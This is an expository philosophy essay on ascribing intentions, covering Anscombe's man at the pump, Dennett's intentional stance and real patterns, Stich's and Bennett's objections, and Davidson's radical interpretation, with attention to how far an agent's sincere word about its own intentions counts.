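# The intentional stance and the agent's authority over its own intentions

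## What an intention is, and two questions about ascribing one

An intention is the state of being set on doing something, or the aim with which someone does something. People often ascribe intentions to one another, mostly without effort, as when they say that a driver who is indicating left intends to turn left. An ascription is a statement that an agent has a given intention, belief or desire, and people usually base it on what the agent does and on the circumstances. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People take that stance towards animals and machines as well as each other. But an agent that can talk may have an account of its own intentions that conflicts with an onlooker's. Philosophers disagree about what would make either account true, and about how much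 the agent's own word should count.

Much of the later discussion starts from Anscombe's short book *Intention* (1957), which introduces the subject under three heads. A person may express an intention for the future ("I am going to paint the fence tomorrow"), may do something intentionally rather than by accident or reflex, and may have a further intention in doing it, as when someone buys paint in order to paint the fence. A theory that starts from only one of these tends to go wrong about the others. Someone who considers only intentions for the future will take an intention to be purely inner, because a person can decide to do something and never act on it, while an account based only on intentional action has no place for that person.

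"Intention" does not look like an ambiguous word, which counts against solving the problem by giving it three meanings. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, says it is not much like "bank". Melamed (2020), in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*, treats Anscombe's refusal to split the word into senses as the conviction that frames her whole book. Anscombe inferred that people who are tempted to distinguish senses in a word that plainly has one are "pretty much in the dark" about the concept.

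### The man at the pump

In her best-known example of intentional action, a man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Somebody else has found a way to contaminate the source with a deadly cumulative poison, whose effects nobody notices until it is too late for a cure. A small group of party chiefs live in the house with their immediate families. The chiefs control a great state, are exterminating the Jews, and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has calculated that if these people die, some good men will come to power, and he has told the pumper about the poison and the calculation.

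Much else is true of the man at the same moment. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, reprints the passage, in which his arm is going up and down, his muscles are contracting, and his nerve fibres are producing substances that interest physiologists. His moving arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one position the shadow looks like a face peering out. The pump's clicks beat out a noticeable rhythm. These descriptions raise the question of what the man is doing.

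Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Suppose someone knocks a cup off a table and explains that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He has explained the event, but he has not given a reason for acting. Someone who is asked why he killed a man and answers "He killed my father" has given one. "For no particular reason" is also an acceptable answer, so a person can act intentionally with no further aim. The question does not apply if the person answers "I was not aware I was doing that".

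That reply may be right about an action under one description but wrong about the same action under another. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are nevertheless the same action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father. Strictly speaking, then, an action is intentional only under a description.

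The question "Why?" separates the descriptions under which the man at the pump acts intentionally from those under which he does not. If asked why he is contracting those muscles or tapping out that rhythm, he can honestly reply that he did not know he was. If asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he will say that he is working the pump, and if asked why he is doing that, he will say that he is filling the cistern. If he has joined the plot, he can answer one more "Why?" by saying that he is poisoning the household. These last four descriptions form a series, in which each later one gives an intention with which he does what the earlier ones describe. For Anscombe, there is one action here under four descriptions, and as Speaks explains her view, we may credit the man either with several intentions or with only the last. The later descriptions hold because of the surroundings, since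 the same arm movement would poison nobody if the pump drew from a clean well.

The condition "if he has joined the plot" matters because the man in the story knows about the poison, but the story doesn't specify his aim. He could know that his pumping will kill people without aiming to kill them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) holds that a man who pumps for pay, and carries on after he learns about the poison, poisons the household intentionally although he neither intends nor desires the harm. Anscombe gave a different classification of the pumper who says that he was only doing his job. Whoever is right, "he poisoned them intentionally" and "he intended to poison them" are different statements, and what follows concerns the second.

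### Desire, prediction and "intentionality"

Most philosophers accept that a person who intends to do something wants to do it, in a thin sense of "want" that covers the man who acts reluctantly out of duty. But a person can want something without intending to bring it about. The pumper might long for the death of the party chiefs for years without being set on anything. Michael Bratman, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention sets out at length, holds that the difference is commitment. An intention controls conduct, the person tends to keep it without reconsidering, and it leads to further reasoning about means. If the pumper is set on poisoning the household, he has to think about how long to pump and when to get away, while a man who merely wishes them dead does not. Bratman also holds that it is irrational to intend two things that one believes one cannot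 both do, although it is not irrational to want both.

Intention also differs from prediction, although the same words can express either. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be making a prediction, and will then support it with evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the course. Or the student may be announcing a plan, and will then justify it with an answer like "I want to annoy my parents", which tells us what makes failing attractive. Speaks, who supplies these answers, notes another that blurs the contrast, "Because I always do what I want". This is evidence that the student will fail, but only if we assume the student intends to fail. Predictions and intentions also go wrong in different ways. A prediction that does not come true was mistaken. If the pumper says "I am going to fill the cistern" and the cistern stays empty, he may have been lying about his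 intention, or he may have had it and failed to carry it out, in which case he was not wrong about what he intended.

Philosophers disagree about how different intentions are from beliefs about the future. Paul Grice pointed out that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it". Some philosophers explain the oddness by holding that intending to act involves believing that one will, or even that an intention is a kind of belief.

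Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the power of minds and mental states to be about something, which is different from having an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Franz Brentano introduced the idea into modern philosophy in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. The pumper's belief that the water is deadly has intentionality because it is about the water. His fear of the guards and his hope for a better government also have intentionality, but none of these three states is an intention. The word "intentional" in "intentional stance" has this wider sense, so the stance covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions.

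### What makes the ascription true, and what a denial is worth

Suppose an onlooker says that the man at the pump intends to poison the household. If this is true, what makes it true? And if the man denies it, how much should his denial count against the claim?

To answer the question of truth, Anscombe wanted to consider first what a man actually does. Most of the time, anyone can look at a man and say immediately what he is doing, and the description will usually give an intention of his. The obvious answer is instead that something inside the man makes the ascription true, since people do form intentions and keep them to themselves, and an intention that nobody ever acts on can be complete. Anscombe thought this observation was misleading because it suggests that what a man does is the last thing to consider.

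Speaks objects that this confuses how we find out about intentions with what they are. Physicists find out about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons are not made of blips. The objection works against any quick argument from how we recognise intentions to what they are, but it leaves open which inner item the intention would be. The most obvious candidate, a statement of intention the agent makes to himself, is a poor one, because the pumper might say to himself "I hereby intend to poison them" and mean it as a joke.

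Philosophers even disagree about whether an intention is a state of mind. Michael Thompson and others who follow Anscombe argue that someone who intends to do something is already in the process of doing it, however little they have done so far. English usage gives some support to this view, since we can say today that "he is visiting the zoo next Thursday", before he has taken a single step. But someone who has bought flour and eggs intending to bake seems to have prepared to bake without having begun. Conditional intentions are even harder for the view to explain. When the pumper intends to raise the alarm if a stranger comes to stay, it is hard to say what he is already in the middle of doing.

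The man's denial might be a lie. That would be a practical problem for courts, but it raises no special puzzle about self-knowledge, since a liar may know perfectly well what he intends. The philosophical difficulty begins when the man is sincere, and it depends on which description he is denying. If he says he had no idea he was tapping out a rhythm, nobody will argue. If he says he did not know he was pumping, his hearers will struggle to understand him. Anscombe thought the same of a man who saws a plank and says he did not know he was sawing one. We would have to search for what he meant; perhaps he has never learned the word. "I do not intend to poison them" falls between these cases, because the movements of his arm fit both the denial and the charge.

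### Three claims about the agent's authority

People often say that an agent has authority over its own intentions. They can mean at least three things by this, and much of the disagreement about it depends on which one they mean.

One claim is that the agent has a way of knowing his own intentions that nobody else has. The pumper can say what he is up to without looking, whereas the onlooker has to watch. Philosophers call this privileged access, though they also use the term for a way of knowing that is only more secure than an observer's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers accept that some such method exists. Gilbert Ryle doubted it. He thought that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of others at most in degree, and that it differs simply because each of us is always around to observe our own behaviour.

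A further claim is that the agent's sincere statement is presumed true, so anyone who rejects it must give a reason. From here on, "first-person authority" means this presumption. The strongest claim is that no further evidence could overturn the agent's statement.

Privileged access does not entail the presumption. Even if the pumper has a way of forming beliefs about his own intentions that no one else has, it may be unreliable, at least where he has strong motives for not admitting to himself that he is killing whole families. His sincere "I do not intend it" would then deserve no more credit than the onlooker's opinion.

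The presumption also doesn't make the agent's word conclusive. Suppose we start by believing the man, and then learn that he asked the poisoner how long the dose would take, slowed down when the cistern ran low on contaminated water, and warned a friend among the servants to drink only wine. We may now reasonably stop believing him, even if we were right to believe him at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-knowledge gives a simple case of sincere error. Kate's therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother, and because Kate trusts the therapist, she accepts this and says so. Few philosophers today, if any, think that people are infallible about all of their mental states.

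The presumption might also hold without privileged access. On a view that some attribute to Wittgenstein, the authority of self-ascriptions comes mainly from social and linguistic practice. Someone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "No, you don't" has, in ordinary circumstances, misunderstood how such talk works. We would then initially credit the pumper's denial because of the rules of the practice, however well or poorly he can observe his own mind.

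Someone might give the agent the final word for two different reasons. The first is that the agent might be unable to make a mistake. The second is that taking oneself to have an attitude might be part of having it, as some philosophers argue about belief. If the second were true of intentions, the question of what makes the ascription true and the question of how much weight the man's denial deserves would largely merge, because his view of himself would be one of the facts that make the ascription true or false.

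Melamed, reading Anscombe, comes close to giving the agent the final word. On this reading, the agent's own expression of intention is the ultimate test of an onlooker's report of what he is intentionally doing, and another onlooker's diagnosis cannot replace it. But the agent has to express the intention rather than infer it from watching himself. If the pumper watches his arm, notes his excitement, and concludes that he must be out to kill these people, he knows about himself only as an onlooker would. Anscombe wrote that "I was not aware I was doing that" is a claim and not a proof, since it may be a lie, so even a reader who follows Melamed has to distinguish a sincere expression of intention from what a man merely says.

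The main positions answer the two questions differently. For Dennett, the man intends to poison the household if treating him as a rational agent with that aim reliably predicts what he does. The intention is a pattern in his behaviour. Donald Davidson ties the truth of the ascription to what a well-informed interpreter could find out, if the interpreter takes the man to be largely rational and largely right about the world. Realists say that the intention is an inner state that helps to cause the pumping, and that he has it or lacks it whether or not any interpreter could tell. Anscombe and her successors hold that a man knows what he is intentionally doing without observing it, and that this knowledge helps to make the action what it is. Self-interpretation theorists such as Peter Carruthers think that he learns about his own attitudes much as other people learn about them, by interpreting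 evidence, so he can be sincere and wrong.

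## Dennett on intentions as patterns in behaviour

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used the example of someone trying to predict a chess computer's next move to distinguish three strategies of prediction, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, as when we say that a branch will break once the snow comes. In principle, we could predict the chess computer's move this way by tracing the electrical energy through its circuits until it printed the move. In practice there are far too many variables, so people mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns ("it won't answer, because it isn't plugged in").

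From the design stance, we ignore what the thing is made of and assume that it will work as designed. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who knew the chess program could predict its move by following its instructions, provided nothing broke. But the best programs of 1971 were too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

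The opponent can still predict the computer's move by asking what the best move would be, given the rules, the aim of winning and what the computer has registered about the position. This is the intentional stance, and an intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict from it. The stance assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good enough to find a rational move, so a prediction can fail because of a flaw in the program or a fault in the hardware. However, the opponent can make the prediction without knowing anything about either. The stance often leaves several moves open, but it usually rules out about nine-tenths of the legal ones.

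### The recipe, and how to repair a failed prediction

Dennett (1981) describes the method step by step in *True Believers*. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out which beliefs, and then which desires, it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we reason from these to what it ought to do, and predict that it will do it.

"Ought" has a fairly definite meaning here. The interpreter ascribes to the agent a belief in every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone who sits in a room all evening does not usually know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, although he could easily have counted, because the ratio does not interest him. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man may think that a closed bank is open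 because he believes, correctly, that a friend told him so and that the friend is usually reliable. The interpreter also ascribes desires for survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and a few other things, and for whatever the agent believes to be a means to them. Bizarre or harmful desires need a special explanation too. The interpreter starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and revises downward as the evidence requires.

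On Dennett's account, to believe something is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Anscombe's man at the pump has heard about the poison, so we ascribe to him the belief that the water is deadly. If we add a desire for the deaths of the party chiefs, we can predict that he will keep pumping, hide what he knows and avoid the water himself. If we add only a desire for his wages, we can still predict the pumping and perhaps the caution about drinking. But if the chiefs moved to another house, a man who wanted only his wages would go on pumping for the new tenants, while the poisoner would have lost his reason to. The interpretation that best predicts his behaviour across such cases also settles what he intends.

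Dennett counted intentions among the states that the intentional stance covers, but his method for predicting behaviour goes straight from beliefs and desires to the act. It has no separate step for the commitment that Bratman thought distinguishes intending from wanting. To predict that the poisoner will keep to last week's plan without reconsidering it, an interpreter has to assume, as part of treating the poisoner as rational, that rational agents usually stick to their plans.

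The order in which people revise the assumptions behind a failed prediction matters. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right, we predict that it will go right. If it goes left, we would first ask whether it had really seen the cat, or whether something on the left attracted it more. Dennett held that people treat one another in the same way. When someone does not react as we expected, we think that he must not have heard, or must not know English, or must care less about the matter than we supposed. We doubt that he is rational only after considering such explanations.

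The interpreter follows this order because beliefs cannot be used to predict behaviour without assuming some rationality to connect them. We might say that a mouse believes there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat on the left it had better not go left. Unless we also assume that the mouse can put these two beliefs together, we cannot rule out that it will walk up to the cat. If the repairs keep failing, the interpreter may abandon the stance for that agent. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant who handles an obsessively contrary patient by exploiting the known pattern of the patient's responses, which is closer to operating a mechanism than to reasoning with a person.

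This freedom to revise makes the method look too easy. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and most wants to stay there, and then correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replied that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance did not help us predict anything new. He also thought that an interpretation of a person can fail outright. Suppose someone insists that a woman who shot herself did not believe the gun was loaded, and explains that a fantasy she once had led her to mistake the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. This defence is so elaborate that we should drop the interpretation.

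### From a useful policy to a real pattern

In 1971 Dennett called the decision to adopt the stance "pragmatic", and "not intrinsically right or wrong". He counted a system as intentional if ascribing beliefs and desires to it helped predict its behaviour, whether or not it really had them. Many readers concluded that he regarded beliefs and intentions as convenient fictions. If intentions are fictions, there is no fact about what the man at the pump intends, so neither he nor the onlooker can be right about it.

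By 1981 Dennett was calling belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, although one that only somebody who takes the intentional stance can detect. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that this phenomenon is a pattern in behaviour. He called his position "mild realism" and placed it between those of Jerry Fodor and Richard Rorty. Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, written in an inner language of thought. Rorty held, as Dennett read him, that the pattern exists only for the people who see it.

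Dennett began with an example simpler than a mind, six printed frames of 900 dots each, arranged in ten rows of ninety. The program that produced them printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, making five black bars, a pattern he called "bar code". He then added random noise that changed some dots to the wrong colour, and varied the amount between frames. In the noisiest frame, nobody could see any bars.

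To send someone a frame exactly, we can always list the colour of every dot. This list, the bit map, takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits. If the frame is nearly perfect, sending the rule for bar code and a list of the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can devise it.

The arithmetic is slightly more complicated than Dennett's presentation suggests. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. If nine dots are wrong, listing them takes about 90 bits, and the rule itself should need only a few dozen more, so the total is far below the bit map's 900 bits. But listing 90 wrong dots would take 900 bits, which saves nothing. At 25 per cent noise, the level in two of Dennett's frames, the list would take 2,250 bits, although the bars in those frames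 are easy to see.

A more efficient code removes the difficulty. Since most of the dots follow the rule, the sender can send short signals for long runs of correct dots and use more bits only where an error occurs. Information theory gives the average length of the best possible code of this kind.

| Share of dots that are wrong | Number of wrong dots | Plain list of exceptions | Best possible code |
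|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | about 73 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 900 bits | about 422 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | about 730 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

At 25 per cent noise, the best code saves about 170 bits, minus the bits needed to state the rule, so bar code is still a real pattern in the frame. At 50 per cent, the code saves nothing, and stating the rule only makes the description longer. By Dennett's criterion, the bars are then no longer in the data, even though we know the program started with them.

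A second example, closer to agents, is John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is either on or off, and one simple rule fixes its next state from the states of its eight neighbours. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the whole grid perfectly. In principle, one could arrange roughly ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. Predicting the grid with the rule would then mean calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who realises that the computer is playing chess can instead look for White's best move. These predictions will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris on the grid may break the computer. For Dennett, people's beliefs and intentions are patterns of this kind in their behaviour.

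Dennett thought that many small processes, shaped by selection for what works, could together produce roughly rational behaviour even though none of them contains the reasoning. A cleaner version of the pattern therefore need not exist somewhere in the head. In support, he quoted Anscombe, who thought that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions", and that it would be absurd to take it as a description of actual mental processes.

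Dennett held that such patterns can be causes, although some readers inferred that they cannot. A restaurant that puts up a sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The beliefs the sign produces predict the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does, and he took this to be causation by any ordinary experimental test.

### The two interpreters of Ella

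The same data can contain several real patterns. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones bets on a plain bar code pattern and allows for a high rate of error. Brown has noticed some regularity in what Jones regards as noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and allows for only 5 per cent error. Brown says his pattern is the real one. Jones replies that he does far less calculation, can place more bets, and is making just as much money.

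*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* connects Dennett's criterion with minimum description length, which selects the rule with the smallest combined length of rule and exceptions. That standard could rank Brown's pattern against Jones's. Dennett's criterion does not rank them, because it requires only that a description be shorter than the bit map, and both of theirs are.

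Dennett then has the same two men interpret a woman called Ella. Each ascribes to her a set of beliefs, desires and intentions, and the two sets are broadly similar but not identical. Sometimes both men predict correctly, and sometimes both are wrong and dismiss the error as noise. When their predictions differ, each man is sometimes right, and there may be no pattern in who is right that would help either improve his interpretation.

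Suppose Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, Jones predicts that she will not, and she does. Dennett thought this would not establish that Brown was right about what she intended, however obvious that seems. Jones can treat his failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett admitted that the evidence would shift sharply in Brown's favour in the last seconds, and that someone who had looked in enough detail might have foreseen her decision earlier. But that person would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and both men had agreed to ignore such detail in exchange for easier predictions.

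He concluded that two interpretations could differ substantially in what they ascribe, and even in what they predict, while no deeper fact made one of them the description of Ella's real beliefs. This claim of indeterminacy is stronger than underdetermination, which means only that the available evidence fits both interpretations, though one of them might still be correct. Davidson accepted indeterminacy too, but he compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thought this comparison made indeterminacy sound too harmless, because rival interpretations can differ even about whether someone will be alive tomorrow.

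The case of Ella shows at most that such a tie is possible. It depends on the stipulation that the two track records stay level in the long run and that neither man can learn from the other's successes. Dennett had written in 1981 that the threat of radically different but equally good interpretations was "practically negligible" for human beings. The suicide also weakens his comparison with the steak and the lobster. Jones may have predicted Ella's behaviour as well as Brown did over the years, but that record reflects his method as a whole. Whether she meant to kill herself is a question about a particular act, and Dennett conceded that the evidence from just before it favours Brown.

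### What the agent's own word is worth

Ella might have told both men what she intended. Dennett discussed such statements in 1971, mostly using beliefs as his example. He argued that the ability to communicate would not have evolved unless speakers mostly said what they believed and mostly believed what was true. People therefore by convention treat a speaker as a special authority on his own beliefs, and Dennett asked what better source there could be.

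This supports the presumption that a sincere speaker is right about himself, without relying on any private way of knowing. Dennett agreed that a person does not have to study his own behaviour before he says what he believes. But if someone challenges his sincerity or his self-knowledge, he has to point to his behaviour.

The convention can conflict with the assumption of rationality. Someone may contradict himself, or sincerely avow a belief that all the evidence is against. We can then override his word and insist that he cannot mean it, or accept it and credit him with an irrational set of beliefs. Dennett thought that neither choice was stable, and that introspection could not settle the matter. However much a person observes within himself, he still has to report it to us, and we still have to decide how to interpret his report.

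When the man at the pump denies that he intends to poison the household, his denial is part of the behaviour that an interpretation has to account for. It is normally very good evidence that he has no such intention, but it is weaker when the rival interpretation also predicts it, since a poisoner who wants to stay alive will deny everything too. A sincere denial is harder to interpret when the person's conduct fits the charge at every point. Dennett held that when people appear to be deceiving themselves, the method does not clearly settle what they believe and want, and that there is then no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. His view therefore implies neither that the man is right nor that he is wrong.

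A person's words may also make his state of mind more definite than it was. Dennett pointed out that nobody could ascribe to a creature without language the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Speakers often have to say something more specific than they meant, as when Dennett's imagined customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. They then have an interest in getting exactly what they asked for. Something similar could happen if a friend asks the man at the pump whether he means to kill the children as well. He may never have settled the question, and his answer may commit him to an aim he did not have a minute earlier. An interpreter could then rely on the answer from that point on, but would be wrong to treat it as a report of an intention the man had already fully formed.

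### The boy at the lemonade stall

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s reprinted in his collected papers, objected that people are not rational in the way the recipe requires. In his example, a neighbourhood boy sells him lemonade and gives him two cents too little in change. By Dennett's account, Stich should first revise his assumptions about the boy's information or goals, and suppose that the boy believes a quarter is worth only 23 cents or wants to cheat. But Stich's first thought is that the boy is not yet very good at mental arithmetic, and most people would think the same.

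Mistakes of this kind are common. An astronaut can see an asteroid, know that its gravity affects his craft, and forget to allow for it when he sets the controls. Desires raise a similar problem. Smith knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a bar at the checkout and eats it anyway. An interpreter who may ascribe only the desires that an agent ought to have cannot say that Smith wanted the chocolate.

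Stich found two answers in Dennett's writings. On the "hard line", the ideal of perfect rationality stays, and where a person falls short of it, we can no longer ascribe beliefs to him and have to change stance. Stich thought this plainly false, because nobody finds it incoherent to say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance. The "soft line" allows imperfect versions of the stance that include particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning. Stich preferred the soft line, but he thought that it no longer needed the ideal. On his own theory, we ascribe a belief to someone by comparing his state with one that we might be in ourselves. We understand the boy's error because we make such errors. But we do not understand a safety officer who has learned that a red light means he must evacuate the building, sees the light, is paying attention, and says that evacuating never occurred to him,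 so we look for a hidden motive.

Dennett took up Stich's cases in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). His general position on lapses, also stated in his other paper of that year, is that when a person's reasoning goes wrong, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes. This is somewhat plausible for the boy. He got the sum wrong, but it is hard to say which false proposition about quarters, prices or subtraction he believed as he handed over the coins. Dennett also accepted that people learn from experience what mistakes others tend to make, as when someone bets that an opponent will forget about a knight once the queen has moved. He thought that this knowledge supplements a framework that still assumes rationality, and that a rigorous version of the knowledge would belong to the design stance.

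Stich is right that we often suspect a familiar weakness before we look for strange beliefs or goals, and Dennett's rule should be amended to reflect this. But the objection does less damage to the ascription of intentions. When Stich decides that the boy is bad at sums, he still supposes that the boy meant to give the right change, because that makes sense of everything except the subtraction. Smith is a harder case because his aim itself is irrational. We can tell that he intended to eat the chocolate without claiming that he ought to have wanted it, because he stared at it, bought it and ate it.

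Stich also attacked Dennett's appeal to evolution. Selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one food and then avoids every food that looks like it will hold many false beliefs about poison, but may live longer as a result. The same reasoning weakens Dennett's argument for the agent's authority, since a tendency to give flattering accounts of one's own motives might also be useful.

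### The thermostat

Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Jonathan Bennett, who agreed with most of Dennett's philosophy of mind, thought this went too far and that one could explain why.

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room close to 68 degrees. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, pointed out that we can instead say that the switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. This second description covers the same cases without mentioning a goal. Bennett held that where one mechanism accounts for all the behaviour, the mechanical account should prevail, and the ascription of beliefs and desires is false. Under his unity condition, we may ascribe thoughts and wants only if they bring together a range of behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers.

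An animal looking for food may run, dig, climb, swim or keep still, and it may respond to sights, smells or sounds. In each case it does what it thinks will get it food. Someone who knows this can predict that it will go after a rabbit without knowing how it will do so. A chameleon catching a fly also seems to act on such a thought, but we would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop ascribing the thought to it if we found that one simple connection ran from the position of the fly to the movement of the tongue. Whether the ascription is correct depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether anybody has discovered it.

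Dennett replied by treating the thermostat as the bottom end of a scale. It has a handful of states, and they are barely about temperature, because the same device connected differently could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagined giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, until it becomes reasonable to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

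The disagreement is smaller than it appears. The improved thermostat would presumably meet Bennett's condition, since no single rule about a switch would cover everything it does. The simple one also does badly by Dennett's later criterion, because "it wants the room at 68 degrees" is hardly a shorter description of its behaviour than the rule about 66 and 70. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) also quoted Dennett's remark that a much too simple mechanical explanation disconfirms the account in terms of beliefs and desires. He advised Dennett to make this an explicit doctrine and to stop using the word "stance", which makes the ascription sound like a matter of choice. With the condition added, the view accounts better for the man at the pump. If he intends to poison the household, he will carry the water in buckets when the handle breaks, and we could not predict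 that from any description of his arm going up and down.

### Usefulness and the observer

Whether the intentional stance is useful depends on who is using it. An engineer does not need to think of a thermostat as wanting anything. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, and so do not need to attribute beliefs and intentions to us. If being an intentional system depends on what helps an observer, we would have intentions relative to one another but not relative to the Martians.

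Dennett answered that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. The Martians can predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they also see that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market, they miss a real pattern.

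Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to pick up a bottle of wine on his way home with the boss. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating every junction and near-collision along the route, so the human's success looks like magic to him.

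This reply answers the charge that nothing is there apart from the observer's convenience. It leaves open whether the observer helps decide what someone intends, and ten years later Dennett accepted that this sometimes happens. When two patterns are equally real, as with Ella, the choice between them is "up to the observer", who decides on practical grounds of his own. In most everyday cases, one interpretation fits far better than its rivals, so this matters little. The choice matters more in a trial, where the prosecution and the defence interpret the accused differently and much depends on which interpretation the jury accepts.

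Dennett was also drawn to an intuition that his account cannot easily accommodate. Stich quotes him as conceding that if some "people" turned out to be organic puppets under remote control from Mars, this would upset what we thought we knew about them as believers and moral agents. Yet their behaviour would be just as predictable from the intentional stance as before. Ned Block drew a similar lesson from an imagined machine that converses by looking up every reply in a table. If such discoveries would change our minds about whether someone has intentions, then how the behaviour is produced matters as well as its pattern.

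## Davidson on what an interpreter could find out

Donald Davidson agreed with Dennett that we find out what people think by making rational sense of what they do. But Dennett's interpreter usually understands what the man at the pump says, whereas Davidson asked how someone who knew neither the man's language nor anything about his beliefs and aims could come to understand him. Davidson called this task radical interpretation. Nobody learns about their neighbours this way, and he did not claim that they do. Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, quotes Davidson as explaining that the point is to consider "what it is about thought and language that makes them interpretable".

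### Working out words, beliefs and aims together

Suppose the pumper utters a sentence whenever he sees the moon and at no other time, and a visitor who does not know his language notices this. Davidson (2001) held, in the essays collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, that such a sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". Then one foggy night the pumper looks at a distant lamp and utters the same sentence. The visitor can keep the translation and ascribe to him the false belief that the lamp is the moon, or change the translation to "There's a round light" and ascribe a true belief to him.

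The difficulty is general, because a speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes. The visitor could infer either the meaning or the belief from the other, but she begins with neither. She does not know his aims either. His pumping suggests that he wants the cistern full if he believes that the pump fills it, but empty if he believes that the pump drains it. He could tell her which he believes, but she does not yet understand him.

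Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes the evidence that Davidson allowed the interpreter. The interpreter knows which sentences the speaker holds true, or would prefer to be true, and in what circumstances. From this she tries to build a finite set of rules for his words and the ways he combines them. For every sentence he could utter, the rules must yield a statement of the form "this sentence is true in his language if and only if the moon is out". She can test the rules by checking whether he accepts new sentences in the circumstances they predict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* points out that such a theory shows how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of their parts, without specifying what kind of thing a meaning is.

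The interpreter cannot use the evidence to choose a theory until she limits what the speaker might believe. She could translate the moon sentence as "There's a fish" if she also assumed he believed that a shining fish crosses the sky at night. She could protect any translation in this way by ascribing enough strange beliefs. So she has to follow the principle of charity and assume that he is mostly right about his surroundings, as she sees them, and that his beliefs mostly fit together.

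Davidson thought that interpreters have no alternative to charity. *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* quotes his remark that anyone who hopes to understand other people has to "count them right in most matters". If the visitor supposed that most of the man's beliefs were false, she would have no reason to say that they were about the moon or the pump, or even that his noises were speech. Charity still allows her to decide that he mistook the lamp for the moon. It also allows for the boy in Stich's example who miscounts the change, since an interpreter can understand his error against a background of things he gets right.

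### All there is to learn

Davidson concluded that what a fully informed interpreter could find out about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and that the same goes for the speaker's beliefs. This does not make the truth depend on what any actual onlooker thinks. Davidson's interpreter has all the evidence an observer could gather without instruments, and she knows which sentences the speaker holds true, including those he never utters, but she may not examine his brain.

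Davidson's main reason was that language is public. People learn it from what others do in circumstances that learner and speaker can both observe, and he thought nothing could be part of a speaker's meaning unless someone could work it out from all the relevant evidence. He also thought that only creatures that communicate through language can have beliefs or intentions, so he denied that other animals have them.

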